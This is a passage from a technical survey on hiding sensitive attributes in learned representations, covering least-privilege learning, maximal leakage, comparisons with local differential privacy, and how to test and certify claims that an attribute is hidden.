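On the biographies, the conditional autoencoder lost less accuracy than Obliviator at similar levels of hiding when Simai and colleagues ran both on embeddings from four language models. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels, which the autoencoder never uses.

| Embeddings | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
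|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing "man" is right 53.7% of the time, so gender was nearly hidden in the first three rows but not in the last. At a stronger setting on BERT, the attacker's accuracy was 54.7%, and profession accuracy fell from about 80.5% before erasure to 72.3%. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method, so a data holder who trains once may get a worse trade-off.

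They also compared their decoder with affine maps, which multiply an embedding by a matrix and add a constant. They tried to make toxic prompts look non-toxic in hidden states from the Qwen2.5-7B language model. An affine map that matches the groups' averages and covariances lowered attackers' accuracy on toxicity from 86.8% to 71.3%. But anyone who knows the map can reverse it, and attackers who did so reached 84.9%. The decoder's output can't be reversed in this way because it passes through a code with fewer numbers. Attackers reached 77.1% on it, well above the 50% they would get by guessing.

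Simai and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the ideal solution. They prove that if the reconstruction error is small, the code has lost little of U, provided that small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U. They have no similar result for the attribute, and the rescaling example showed that a small HSIC doesn't by itself limit what an attacker can learn.

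Both methods also approximate the kernel with a finite number of random features (1,500 to 6,000 for Obliviator). Making the groups' averages equal on those features does not guarantee independence, even with unlimited data. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

Some dependence remained in the finished codes. On tweets with equal numbers from each racial group, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race from the autoencoder's codes with 57.3% accuracy, an advantage of nearly 0.15, while a neural network reached only 52.9%. For the same task and attribute, Elazar and Goldberg's attackers reached 63.1% on an adversarially trained encoder, though the text model was different.

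Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly on the two tweet datasets. They measured the HSIC between held-out codes and race labels, repeated the measurement with the labels randomly shuffled, and rejected independence if the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. If the codes were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. With 1,000 people per test, none of the 20 tests on either dataset rejected independence. With 2,000, four of 20 did on each dataset, and with 5,000, 13 did on one and 10 on the other.

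## Can a representation reveal the task and nothing else?

The methods covered so far hide an attribute named in advance. But a shopper who wants to hide her age may also want to hide her religion and her health, and a recipient can look for attributes the data holder never considered. This is a practical concern because Song and Shmatikov found overlearning, in which a model learns to represent attributes unrelated to the task it was trained for. Several papers published between 2018 and 2022 therefore proposed a more ambitious goal, least-privilege learning, in which a recipient can use the representation to predict the task label and nothing else.

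The name comes from computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed that every program and user of a system should have only the privileges that their job requires. Stadler and colleagues carry this over to representations by treating the ability to infer an attribute as a privilege. The goal also resembles data minimization, the principle of collecting only the data that a task strictly needs, which Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe as a foundation of privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, use "least privilege" for something different, namely limiting how much of a language model's internal computation each request can use.)

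Stadler and colleagues gave the first formal definition of least-privilege learning. They proved that when labels are uncertain, any representation that is useful for a task must leak at least as much about some other attribute as it reveals about the task.

### Gain over guessing

Stadler and colleagues measure leakage with the logarithm of a ratio of accuracies, as in the first section:

gain(S; Z) = log₂ (best accuracy with Z / best accuracy without Z).

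A gain of 1 bit means Z doubles the attacker's accuracy, whether from 50% to 100% or from 0.1% to 0.2%. Usefulness is the same quantity for the task label Y. If half the population has a positive label and a recipient can predict the label from Z with 90% accuracy, usefulness is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. The theorems below also hold if usefulness means the mutual information I(Y; Z).

The most literal version of the promise sets a limit γ and requires gain(S; Z) ≤ γ for every attribute S other than the task label. An attribute is anything that depends on the input, possibly with added randomness, including properties nobody has named. The first theorem states that no representation with usefulness above γ can meet this requirement.

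This version fails trivially because it covers attributes that are almost identical to the task label. If an attribute equals the label except for one person in a million, anyone who can predict the label can predict the attribute almost as well. Stadler and colleagues consider this version unnecessarily strict, since people who use a service must be willing to reveal the label itself.

### Allowing for what the label reveals

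Their main definition therefore allows for fundamental leakage, measured as the accuracy of an attacker who knows only the true label. It compares this attacker with one who has both the label and the representation:

gain(S; Z | Y) = log₂ (best accuracy with Z and Y / best accuracy with Y alone).

A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if this gain is at most γ for every attribute S. At γ = 0, the representation reveals nothing about any attribute beyond what the label already reveals. This is the conditional target from the first section, applied to all attributes.

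Even a representation with γ = 0 can permit harmful inferences, because fundamental leakage remains. Stadler and colleagues give an example from LFWA+, a set of labelled face photographs. The labels "Attractive" and "Male" have a correlation of −0.31, which is enough for a prediction of attractiveness to improve guesses about gender. Someone who agrees to have their attractiveness predicted may not expect this. A service provider can't list every attribute that a label reveals, but it can test for the most sensitive ones and tell users the results. *On the fundamental limits of privacy-enhancing technologies* (Stadler, 2024) finds a similar problem in digital proximity tracing, where some risks come from the system's core function and no design choice can remove them.

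The second theorem assumes that every label has a nonzero probability for every input. Under that assumption, a representation whose usefulness exceeds γ cannot satisfy the least-privilege principle with parameter γ. This is the same limit on usefulness as in the first theorem, so allowing for fundamental leakage doesn't relax it.

### Maximal leakage

The proof relies on a measure from Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. They were studying side channels, such as the timing of network packets, which can help an eavesdropper guess what someone is typing. The designer of such a system doesn't know which secret the eavesdropper wants. Maximal leakage is the largest gain that Z gives about any attribute of the input X, and it has a simple formula when X and Z take finitely many values:

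L(X→Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_x Pr(Z = z | X = x).

To see why no attribute can exceed this, write the attacker's accuracy as a sum over the codes it might see:

Σ_z max_s Σ_x Pr(x) Pr(s | x) Pr(z | x).

Replacing Pr(z | x) with its largest value over all inputs cannot decrease the sum. The remaining sum over x, Σ_x Pr(x) Pr(s | x), equals Pr(s), which is at most the accuracy of the best guess without Z. Dividing the bound by that accuracy gives the sum in the formula.

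A deterministic encoder always gives an input the same code, so the maximum probability of each code in use, taken over inputs, is 1. Maximal leakage is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of codes in use. Releasing a single bit leaks 1 bit, and an encoder that gives each of 10,000 records a different code leaks 13.3 bits.

Some attribute always reaches the maximum. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely photographs and the released bit is 1 for half of them. If the attribute is which photograph the person submitted, the bit doubles the attacker's accuracy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, a gain of 1 bit. When some inputs are more common than others, Issa and colleagues use an attribute they call "shattering", which randomly splits each common input into "shards" that are no more common than the rarest input.

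Maximal leakage stays the same if the attacker chooses the attribute after seeing the representation, can make several guesses, or only needs an approximate guess. When recipients combine two representations that an encoder computed with separate randomness, the joint maximal leakage is at most the sum of the individual maximal leakages. Leakage about one named attribute can exceed the sum for the individual representations, as the earlier example of two coin tosses showed.

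The first theorem follows quickly, because the task label is itself an attribute of the input and its gain can't exceed L(X→Z). For the second theorem, the formula becomes

L(X→Z | Y) = log₂ max_y Σ_z max_x Pr(Z = z | X = x),

where the inner maximum now covers only inputs that could have label y. If every label is possible for every input, this restriction excludes nothing and the two formulas agree. Usefulness is then at most L(X→Z), which equals L(X→Z | Y), which is at most γ.

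A result by Issa and colleagues implies that the theorem holds under a weaker assumption, namely that the same label is possible for every input. For example, if doctors sometimes miss an illness but never diagnose it in a healthy patient, a negative label is possible for everyone, so the theorem still holds.

### Which attribute does one released bit reveal?

Suppose the encoder releases only its prediction of a balanced label and that, for every input, the prediction matches the true label 90% of the time. Usefulness is then 0.85 bits, and maximal leakage is 1 bit whether or not we condition on the true label. The released bit therefore satisfies the least-privilege principle only if γ is at least 1.

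Even an attacker who already knows a person's true label can learn the full bit from the prediction. Suppose the prediction is wrong for 10% of the people with each label. Let S be 0 if the prediction is wrong for this person, and otherwise a random whole number from 1 to 9. All ten values are equally likely whichever label the person has, so an attacker who knows only the label guesses S correctly 10% of the time. An attacker who also has the prediction can check whether it was wrong. If it was, S must be 0, so the attacker is right for that 10% of people. For the other 90%, the attacker guesses one of nine numbers and is right for another 10% of people in total, which doubles the accuracy to 20%.

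This attribute depends on the true label as well as the input. If attributes could depend only on the input, the gain would be at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The true label matches the released bit 90% of the time for every input, so an attacker with only the label could use it in place of the bit and do at least 90% as well. For the 1,000 photographs, an attacker who knows the label can reach an accuracy of 0.18%, and adding the prediction raises it only to 0.2%.

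Under that narrower definition, the released bit would have a usefulness of 0.85 bits and a leakage of at most 0.15, so the trade-off would not hold. Issa and colleagues call the broader definition conservative and say the narrower one seems considerably harder to analyse. The example also contradicts Stadler and colleagues' interpretation that knowing the label does not affect the attribute with the largest gain. With equally likely photographs, that attribute is the identity of the photograph. Its gain falls from 1 bit to 0.15 once the label is known, and a different attribute becomes the worst case.

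There is still a good reason to include attributes that depend on the true label. A patient's treatment, for example, depends on the actual illness, including aspects that an X-ray doesn't show. Restricting the definition to attributes of the X-ray would exclude treatment, which a hospital might want to hide.

### A trace of label noise changes the verdict

If the task label is a fixed function of the input, the encoder can compute the label and release only that. The representation then reveals nothing beyond the label, so the least-privilege principle holds with γ = 0. Usefulness is also at its maximum, which is one bit for a balanced binary label.

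Now suppose that, for every input, the true label has a one-in-a-million chance of differing from this function's output. The encoder releases the same bit as before, but the leakage given the label rises from 0 to 1 bit. The attribute S that attains this leakage works like the earlier one, but takes a million values instead of ten. The attacker's accuracy rises from one in a million to two in a million. The mutual information I(X; Z | Y) rises only from 0 to about 0.00002 bits.

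The jump occurs because maximal leakage depends on which inputs are possible, not on how likely they are. Without noise, only inputs with a positive prediction can have a positive label, but noise makes any label possible for any input. The definition at γ = 0 requires all inputs that could share a label to have the same distribution of codes. With noise, this applies to all inputs, so the representation must be constant or pure noise.

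A single ambiguous photograph has a large effect. Suppose this photograph could have either of two labels and all the rest have definite labels. Releasing the prediction for everyone then leaks 1 bit, because the ambiguous photograph's code can occur with a label that never otherwise appears with that code. If the encoder tosses a coin for this photograph and releases the definite label for the rest, the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, while usefulness stays close to 1 bit. Stadler and colleagues leave open what is achievable when their assumption fails. This example shows that usefulness can then exceed leakage even if some labels are uncertain.

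Issa and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate maximal leakage reliably unless the probability of the rarest possible input has a known lower limit. An input too rare to appear in the sample may have its own code, which would increase the leakage.

Stadler and colleagues argue that their assumption is realistic for labels that depend on human judgement, such as whether someone is smiling or attractive, because annotators disagree and make mistakes. That seems right for many tasks involving faces or emotions, but it is less convincing when a rule determines the label from the record, such as whether a purchase history includes a particular product.

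### Does the worst-case attribute matter to anyone?

Few people would want to hide a random number mixed with a record of the model's mistakes. The theorem shows only that some attribute leaks, and that attribute may be as artificial as this one.

Stadler and colleagues reply that the original promise was to leak "nothing else", so a definition that covers only some attributes would not meet that promise. They mention restricting the definition to attributes that can be identified efficiently, but say this would need different mathematics. They add that their measure is already weaker than standard privacy definitions because it averages over the population.

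The theorem is a fair objection to the literal promise of revealing the task and nothing else, but it doesn't imply that a useful representation reveals race, sex or any other particular attribute. In an earlier example, the input consisted of S and two unrelated bits. Sharing one of the unrelated bits leaks 1 bit by the theorem's measure but reveals nothing about S. The theorem therefore allows a named attribute to be removed perfectly, though this may reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on how the attribute and the task are related.

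A small γ gives strong protection. Under the first definition with γ = 0.1, an attacker who knows nothing else about the person can raise its accuracy on a balanced binary attribute from 50% to at most 53.6%. But the same limit applies to the recipient's accuracy on a balanced binary task label.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, draw the line differently. They aim to hide features that are hard to guess, such as the details of one person's record, and allow the disclosure of features that are easy to guess. Their measure applies the same kind of comparison to each output separately instead of averaging:

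ℓ(X→z) = log₂ max_x ( Pr(X = x | Z = z) / Pr(X = x) ).

If this never exceeds 1 bit, no output can more than double an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of guessing someone's exact record can reach at most 0.2%, so the record stays well hidden, but one with a 50% chance of guessing someone's sex might reach 100%.

This definition suits passwords, identities and detailed histories. It gives little protection to the attributes that most papers on censoring try to hide, such as sex, broad racial category or the presence of a chest tube, because these are already easy to guess. The definition allows useful releases because it permits disclosures that those papers try to prevent.

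### Is least privilege cheaper than local differential privacy?

Some of the papers that proposed least-privilege learning hoped that it would preserve more accuracy than differential privacy. The relevant variant here is local differential privacy, in which each person's data is randomised before it leaves their control. It requires

Pr(Z = z | X = x) ≤ 2^ε · Pr(Z = z | X = x′)

for every code z and every pair of inputs x and x′. (Most authors use e in place of 2.) Whatever code the recipient sees, any other input could have produced it almost as easily if ε is small.

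Local differential privacy implies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε. To prove this, fix any input x′. The sum in the formula for maximal leakage is then at most

Σ_z 2^ε Pr(Z = z | X = x′) = 2^ε,

because the probabilities of all codes add up to 1. Maximal leakage is therefore at most ε. Taking the true label into account can't increase it, since the maximum then covers fewer inputs.

Stadler and colleagues conclude that, where their second theorem applies, least-privilege learning can't be an alternative to differential privacy that loses less usefulness. The theorem does place the same upper limit on both, since usefulness can't exceed γ under least-privilege learning or ε under differential privacy. But an encoder can reach that limit only under the least-privilege principle. Issa and colleagues prove that the ε of local differential privacy is strictly larger than maximal leakage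 unless the output is independent of the input.

The gap can be large even for one bit. Suppose the label is balanced with negligible but nonzero noise, and the encoder sometimes flips its prediction at random. The table shows the best task accuracy under each definition.

| Limit on γ or ε | Least-privilege principle | Local differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 58.6% |
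| 0.85 | 90.1% | 64.3% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 66.7% |

For instance, an encoder that flips its binary prediction 10% of the time has a maximal leakage of 0.85 bits. It satisfies local differential privacy only if ε is at least log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.17.

Encoders with the same maximal leakage can protect people very differently, however. Suppose there are 1,000 possible records, and an encoder outputs a person's full record with probability 1/1,000 and a blank otherwise. Its maximal leakage is log₂(0.999 + 1,000 × 0.001), just under 1 bit, about the same as for a single predicted label. Yet it completely exposes one person in a thousand on average. Local differential privacy rules this encoder out for any ε, because an output containing a record could only have come from someone with that record. If the records are equally likely, the measure of Saeidian and colleagues also assigns a high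 leakage, almost 10 bits, to every output that contains one.

The least-privilege principle can therefore lose less accuracy than local differential privacy, partly because it tolerates rare, severe disclosures. The difference is much larger if the label is a fixed function of the input, because the encoder can then release the label with γ = 0, whereas local differential privacy never permits releasing it without randomisation. When labels are noisy, the theorem rules out combining high usefulness with a small γ. At a limit of 0.1, the recipient can do little better than guessing under either definition.

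### Twelve attributes of a face

The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary attributes leak, which Stadler and colleagues tested experimentally. They selected 12 LFWA+ labels that they considered subjective enough for their assumption to hold. In each pair of labels, one was the task and the other was the attribute an attacker tried to infer.

The researchers gave the attacker 20% of the 13,143 photographs as auxiliary data and used the rest to train and test a small image classifier. The representation was the output of the classifier's last layer, which should in theory be the most specific to the task. The attacker ran its own photographs through the encoder and trained a random forest of 50 decision trees to predict the attribute from the resulting representations and the true task labels. A second attacker used only the task label, guessing the most common attribute value among people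 with that label. The difference between the two attackers' success rates measures what the representation adds to fundamental leakage. The researchers ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

For every task, the representation gave the attacker a larger gain on at least one other attribute than it gave the recipient on the task. For example, a classifier trained to detect smiling helped the attacker infer whether the person was labelled "White". One trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained on heavy makeup revealed pale skin and attractiveness.

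Stadler and colleagues then took the attribute that leaked most for each task and censored it using gradient reversal with a weight of 100. Leakage of that attribute fell, but leakage of another rose. In every case, the attacker could still find an attribute with a larger gain than the task.

The comparison between the two gains depends on how common each label is. If 80% of people share the same task label, even perfect prediction has a usefulness of only log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, while a balanced attribute could have a gain of up to 1 bit. An attribute can therefore score higher than the task without being easier to predict. Still, any gain over the label-only attacker is a leak, and the leaked attributes are ones that people have names for and may want to hide.

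The experiments also can't test the theorem. Even if none of the 11 other attributes had leaked, the theorem would still guarantee that some attribute did. The theorem also doesn't predict that censoring one attribute will increase leakage of another. The experiments found that effect using gradient reversal on these photographs, and a different method might not produce it.

Other results were similar but sometimes less uniform. On Adult, with income as the task and maximum-entropy training, the attacker's gain exceeded the task's for two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex). Stadler and colleagues found at least one such attribute for every task in a dataset of 5.2 million Texas hospital records, in a larger image model, and in earlier layers of the original classifier. They also found one when the attacker saw only gradients, the updates participants share when training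 a model together.

### What later work adds

A recipient can't tell from a representation's performance whether it follows the least-privilege principle. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with face photographs from CelebA. The researchers added one number to a trained classifier's representation that encoded an attribute unrelated to the task. The classifier didn't use the extra number, so all its predictions stayed the same. They repeated this for each of the 39 attributes other than the one the classifier predicted.

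Linear classifiers could then recover every appended attribute perfectly (AUROC of 1). AUROC rose by 0.137 on average, with increases from 0.023 to 0.320. Appending random or shuffled numbers had essentially no effect. The increases imply that the original representation already allowed an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.98 for these attributes, so it revealed much more than the task.

Even a model's output can contain more than the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines the logits (the scores for possible next tokens) of a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. A moderately large set of the top logits retained information about parts of the image that had no bearing on the question and didn't change the probability of answering "yes". By the maximal leakage formula, a service that returns only the answer can leak at most 1 bit per question. That limit doesn't apply if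 the service also returns the top logits, which could reveal a sensitive attribute of an uploaded photograph in response to an unrelated question.

*InfoDecom* is a recent defence for split inference that follows the least-privilege idea without promising to remove everything else. As *InfoDecom* (2025) describes, it first removes visual information that the task doesn't need, then reduces the remaining mutual information, and finally adds noise. Maximal leakage helps explain why the order makes sense. If an encoder outputs a number that can be anywhere between −a and a, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the leakage is

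log₂(1 + 2a/(σ√(2π))).

With a = σ, this is about 0.85 bits. If the encoder outputs 128 such numbers that can vary freely, the total is about 108 bits, so dropping those the task doesn't need reduces leakage without more noise. Issa and colleagues show that if a number has no upper or lower limit, maximal leakage remains infinite even after adding independent noise.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) presents a protection method that it calls "non-degrading", meaning that the method doesn't reduce task accuracy. But the paper acknowledges that an attacker with suitable auxiliary data may still infer a sensitive attribute from the representation if the attribute is correlated with the task label or with the features used to predict it. This claim is much weaker than saying that the representation reveals the task and nothing else, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

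## How should a claim that an attribute is hidden be tested?

The least-privilege theorem doesn't rule out an encoder that hides one named attribute, such as sex or the presence of a chest tube. The evidence for a claim to have hidden one is usually an experiment in which classifiers failed to predict the attribute from the representation. Such an experiment can reveal a leak but can't prove there isn't one, so its value depends on how hard the experimenters tried to find one.

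### Describing the attacker

A representation can hide an attribute from one attacker but not from another, so testers should first describe what the attacker sees, knows and can compute.

Tests differ in whether the attacker can use the encoder. *Evaluating Trade-offs in Computer Vision Between Attribute Privacy, Fairness and Utility* (Paul, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker run any image through it, while Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the shared representations.

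The attacker's knowledge of the method also matters. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing gender and ethnicity from the embeddings that face recognition systems store. One of these, PE-MIU, cuts each embedding into blocks and stores them in random order, without removing anything. When each block had at least 32 numbers, an attacker who knew what ordinary embeddings look like could work out the order. The attacker could then predict the attributes with accuracy at most 11 points lower than from unprotected embeddings.

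When anyone can download the embeddings, testers have little reason to assume that an attacker has limited models or time. Showing that nobody can reconstruct the original data is also not enough. According to *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025), attackers can infer attributes such as age and gender even from irreversible hashes of face embeddings.

### Running the test

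1. Freeze the encoder and discard its training adversary. Elazar and Goldberg showed with tweets that such an adversary can miss what a new attacker finds. Öztürk and colleagues saw the same in a variant of their own method. The classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but a new neural network reached at least 62.2% on the same encoders.

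2. Train new attackers of several kinds on the auxiliary data, because each kind finds different patterns. Öztürk and colleagues used logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine. After erasure with LEACE, the accuracy of logistic regression on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%. The neural network's accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 95.8% before erasure. An automated search like that of Cerrato and colleagues covers still more kinds.

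3. Run the same attackers on the uncensored embeddings. If they fail there too, their failure on the censored ones is no evidence that censoring worked. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) includes a comparison of this type, with the same classifier design trained on protected face data and on raw images. Some faults appear only after censoring, however. When the censored embeddings lay very close together, one of Öztürk and colleagues' networks assigned every photograph to the larger group, because its inputs had not been rescaled and its training gave the larger group more weight.

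4. Score the attackers on people who appear nowhere in their training data. Otherwise an attacker can recognise someone it has already seen and look up the answer. Öztürk and colleagues excluded 552 people from their ethnicity test because they shared a name with someone in the training data.

5. Repeat the test for attributes that nobody tried to hide. The recipient chooses what to look for, and Stadler and colleagues found that censoring one attribute could increase the leakage of another.

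6. Measure usefulness on the same version of the encoder. Two methods in Öztürk and colleagues' comparison had settings that reduced gender prediction almost to chance, but the embeddings then matched fewer than 0.1% of photographs of the same person.

### What could the attacker have guessed anyway?

An attacker's score means little unless compared with the score of a guess made without the representation. Several such guesses are possible, and each comparison tests something different.

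The simplest baseline is to guess the larger group every time. Subtracting its accuracy from the attacker's removes the part that comes from unequal group sizes. The attacker that Klein and Nabi used on the Adult data, for example, scored below this baseline. But if the attribute is rare, this subtraction can make a serious leak look negligible.

A second baseline is the best guess of the attribute from the task label alone. It suits a recipient who is allowed to learn the label, since the label already reveals that much about the attribute. In the hospital data of He and colleagues, the diagnosis alone identifies chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.886. An embedding with an AUROC of 0.90 would exceed this baseline by only 0.014, yet anyone who obtained it could tell quite reliably who had a tube. If an attacker wasn't supposed to learn the diagnosis, the data holder should count everything the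 embedding reveals about chest tubes as leakage, including what the diagnosis alone would reveal.

The third baseline uses whatever else the attacker knows about the person. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, studied attackers who know every column of a person's record except one and try to infer the missing value with help from a model trained on that record and many others. Imputation, a long-established statistical practice, fills in missing values from the known ones without access to the model.

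On US census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time. Imputation was right 82% of the time, and the best attack on the model was right 83% of the time. Two earlier published attacks were right 65% and 6% of the time, so both did worse than a guess that ignores the record. Most of the best attack's success came from ordinary correlations between columns.

The same comparison works for a representation. If W stands for the other known facts, the tester trains one attacker on W and another on W and Z together. The second attacker needs both, because two facts that reveal nothing separately can identify the attribute in combination. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a measure for this purpose, conditional usable information. For attackers from a family V it is

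I_V(Z → S | W) = H_V(S | W) − H_V(S | W, Z),

where H_V is the lowest average log loss that any attacker in V can reach.

The result depends on how much auxiliary data the imputing attacker has. Jayaraman and Evans asked attackers to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 hospital records, about 28% of which belonged to Hispanic patients. The table shows the share of picks that were correct.

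| Auxiliary records | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's internal values | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, the model added almost nothing to what imputation could infer. With 50 records, imputation did no better than picking at random, while the attack on the model's internal values was right half the time. A tester who gives the imputing attacker 5,000 records would therefore conclude that the model is harmless, even though an actual attacker with only 50 gains a great deal from it. For this reason, Jayaraman and Evans count an inference about the whole population as a privacy risk if the attacker didn't already know the population well.

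W should also include only facts that the attacker can get elsewhere. Suppose an embedding reveals someone's neighbourhood, and the attacker uses the neighbourhood to infer ethnicity. If the tester includes the neighbourhood in W, the subtraction leaves a leak that the embedding caused out of the result. A justified subtraction shows who is responsible for the exposure but doesn't reduce it, so a report should also give the attacker's raw score.

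### Why accuracy can conceal a serious leak

Suppose 5% of people have an attribute, and an attacker detects it in 60% of them while raising false alarms for 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 500 have the attribute. The attacker flags 300 of these and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 190 of the other 9,500. That makes 390 errors, for an accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 95% for always answering "no".

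| Measure | Without the representation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 96.1% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two groups' accuracies) | 50% | 79% |
| Inference advantage | 0 | 0.58 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the attribute | 5% | 61% |
| Remaining uncertainty about the attribute | 0.29 bits | 0.19 bits |

Accuracy rises by about one point even though the attacker finds most of the people with the attribute and is usually right about those it flags. The logarithm of the accuracy ratio, which Stadler and colleagues use, is only 0.017 bits. If the false alarm rate were 4% instead of 2%, guesses based on the flags would be 94.2% accurate, which is worse than always answering "no". An accuracy test would then detect no leak, although the advantage would still be 0.56 and a flagged person would have the attribute with 44% probability.

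Balanced accuracy and the advantage avoid this problem. For a binary attribute, the advantage is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Balanced accuracy also works with more than two groups, where guessing gives a score of one divided by the number of groups.

Both are still averages, however, so an attacker who identifies 1% of a group with certainty and learns nothing about anyone else has an advantage of only 0.01. Testers can detect such an attacker by reporting the detection rate at a very low false alarm rate, or by checking the predictions the attacker is most confident about, as Jayaraman and Evans did with their 100 picks.

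Leakage can also be calculated for each person. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version of usable information, which compares the probability given to the true answer with and without the data. In the example, for someone who has the attribute and is correctly flagged, that probability rises from 5% to 61%, a gain of log₂(0.61/0.05), or 3.6 bits. For someone who has it but is missed, the probability falls to 2%, which counts as −1.2 bits because the representation misled the attacker. The average over all 10,000 people is only 0.10 bits.

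### How many people does a test need?

Even a perfect attacker's score would vary from one test sample to another. With n independent test records and a true accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

When an attacker's accuracy is near 50% on 1,000 records divided equally between two groups, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 points either way. A measured accuracy of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of 53%. Reducing the margin to one point requires about 9,600 records, since 1.96² × 0.25/0.01² = 9,604.

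The margin for the advantage is twice the margin for accuracy, because each percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 0.02 of advantage. The 1,000 records give a margin of 0.062, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 38,400 records.

For a rare attribute, the size of the smaller group matters most. If 5% of people have the attribute, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about 50 of them, so the margin of error on a 60% detection rate is nearly 14 points. With a sample of 10,000, it is still 4.3 points. Testing extra people from the rare group and calculating the two rates separately is more efficient than enlarging the random sample.

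These formulas apply to independent records, and several photographs of one person aren't independent. If a test uses ten photographs each of 100 people, and the attacker is always right or always wrong about a given person, the effective sample size is 100. The margin near 50% is then almost ten points. Öztürk and colleagues handled this by resampling the 3,531 people in their face recognition test, rather than the individual photographs, 1,000 times and recalculating the results each time.

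Trying many attackers distorts the result in the other direction. If ten attackers guess independently on 1,000 balanced records, the best will score about 52.4% on average by luck. Öztürk and colleagues give this bias as their reason for calling any score up to 52.5% near chance for gender. A tester with enough data can avoid this bias by choosing the best attacker on one set of people and scoring it once on another.

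None of these margins allow for a better attacker that nobody has trained.

### Why failed attacks prove little

Usable information gives a way to state what an attack has shown. If an attacker from a family V predicts S from Z with an average log loss of L bits, then

H(S) − L ≤ I_V(Z → S) ≤ I(S; Z),

provided that V includes the best constant guess. The limit on the far right is the one given earlier for training adversaries. The middle term separates two reasons why an attack can underestimate the leakage: the attacker may not be the best one in its family, and the family may not include the best possible attacker.

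A successful attack therefore shows that the representation leaks information about the attribute. For two groups of equal size, H(S) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.8 bits shows that at least 0.2 bits leak, whatever the attacker's design. A loss of 1 bit shows only that the leakage is at least zero, which is true of every representation.

How much a weak result means depends on how large a family of attackers was tested. Paul and colleagues tested censored chest X-ray representations with a linear attacker. In their most private setting, its accuracy at predicting race fell from 38.7% to 33.5%, where guessing gives 25%. Race is therefore at least this predictable from the representations, and a neural network might predict it better. The difference can be large, as in the LEACE results, where logistic regression was at chance and a neural network reached 96%.

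A failed attack is more informative if the same attackers can detect a weak, known signal about the attribute that the tester has added to the representation. The tester can also plot the attackers' accuracy against the amount of auxiliary data. If accuracy is still rising at the largest amount, an attacker with more data would probably do better. But these checks cover only the kinds of leak that the tester has thought of, and covering the rest requires an upper limit on what any attacker can achieve.

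### Certificates for encoders with few outputs

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a limit by restricting the encoder to a few possible outputs, called cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so an attacker can do no better than a lookup table that names one group for each cell. The data holder can find the best table by counting, without training an attacker.

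In the first section's example, Z could be a, b or c, and the best attacker had an advantage of 0.3. If the groups are equal in size, cells a and c each contain 35% of people and cell b contains the other 30%. The best table is right for 71% of the people in a and c and half of those in b, which is 65% overall. The advantage is therefore 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, as before.

The data holder has only a sample and doesn't know the true percentages, so Jovanović and colleagues replace each one with an upper confidence limit:

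1. If the group sizes are unknown, estimate them with a margin of error. The holder may use the encoder's training data for this step, because the group sizes don't depend on the encoder.
2. In a new sample, count how many people in each cell belong to each group. For each cell, calculate an upper limit on the accuracy of the better answer. Jovanović and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for a sample of any size.
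3. In another sample, average these limits according to how often each cell occurs. Add a margin for sampling error in those frequencies, using Hoeffding's inequality.
4. Double the result and subtract one.

Each step has a small chance of failing, and the holder chooses these chances so that they add up to 5%. The final number is then, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on every attacker's advantage.

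In the three-cell example, suppose the group sizes are known and the samples happen to match the true percentages. With 1,000 people in each sample, the certified limit is about 0.44, well above the true 0.3. With 100,000 it is about 0.31. (These figures allot 4% of the permitted error to step 2 and 1% to step 3.)

The calculation also shows why an ordinary neural encoder can't get a certificate this way. If everyone has a different representation, each cell in the sample contains one person. One person provides almost no information about the other people who would fall in that cell, so the upper limit is close to 1.

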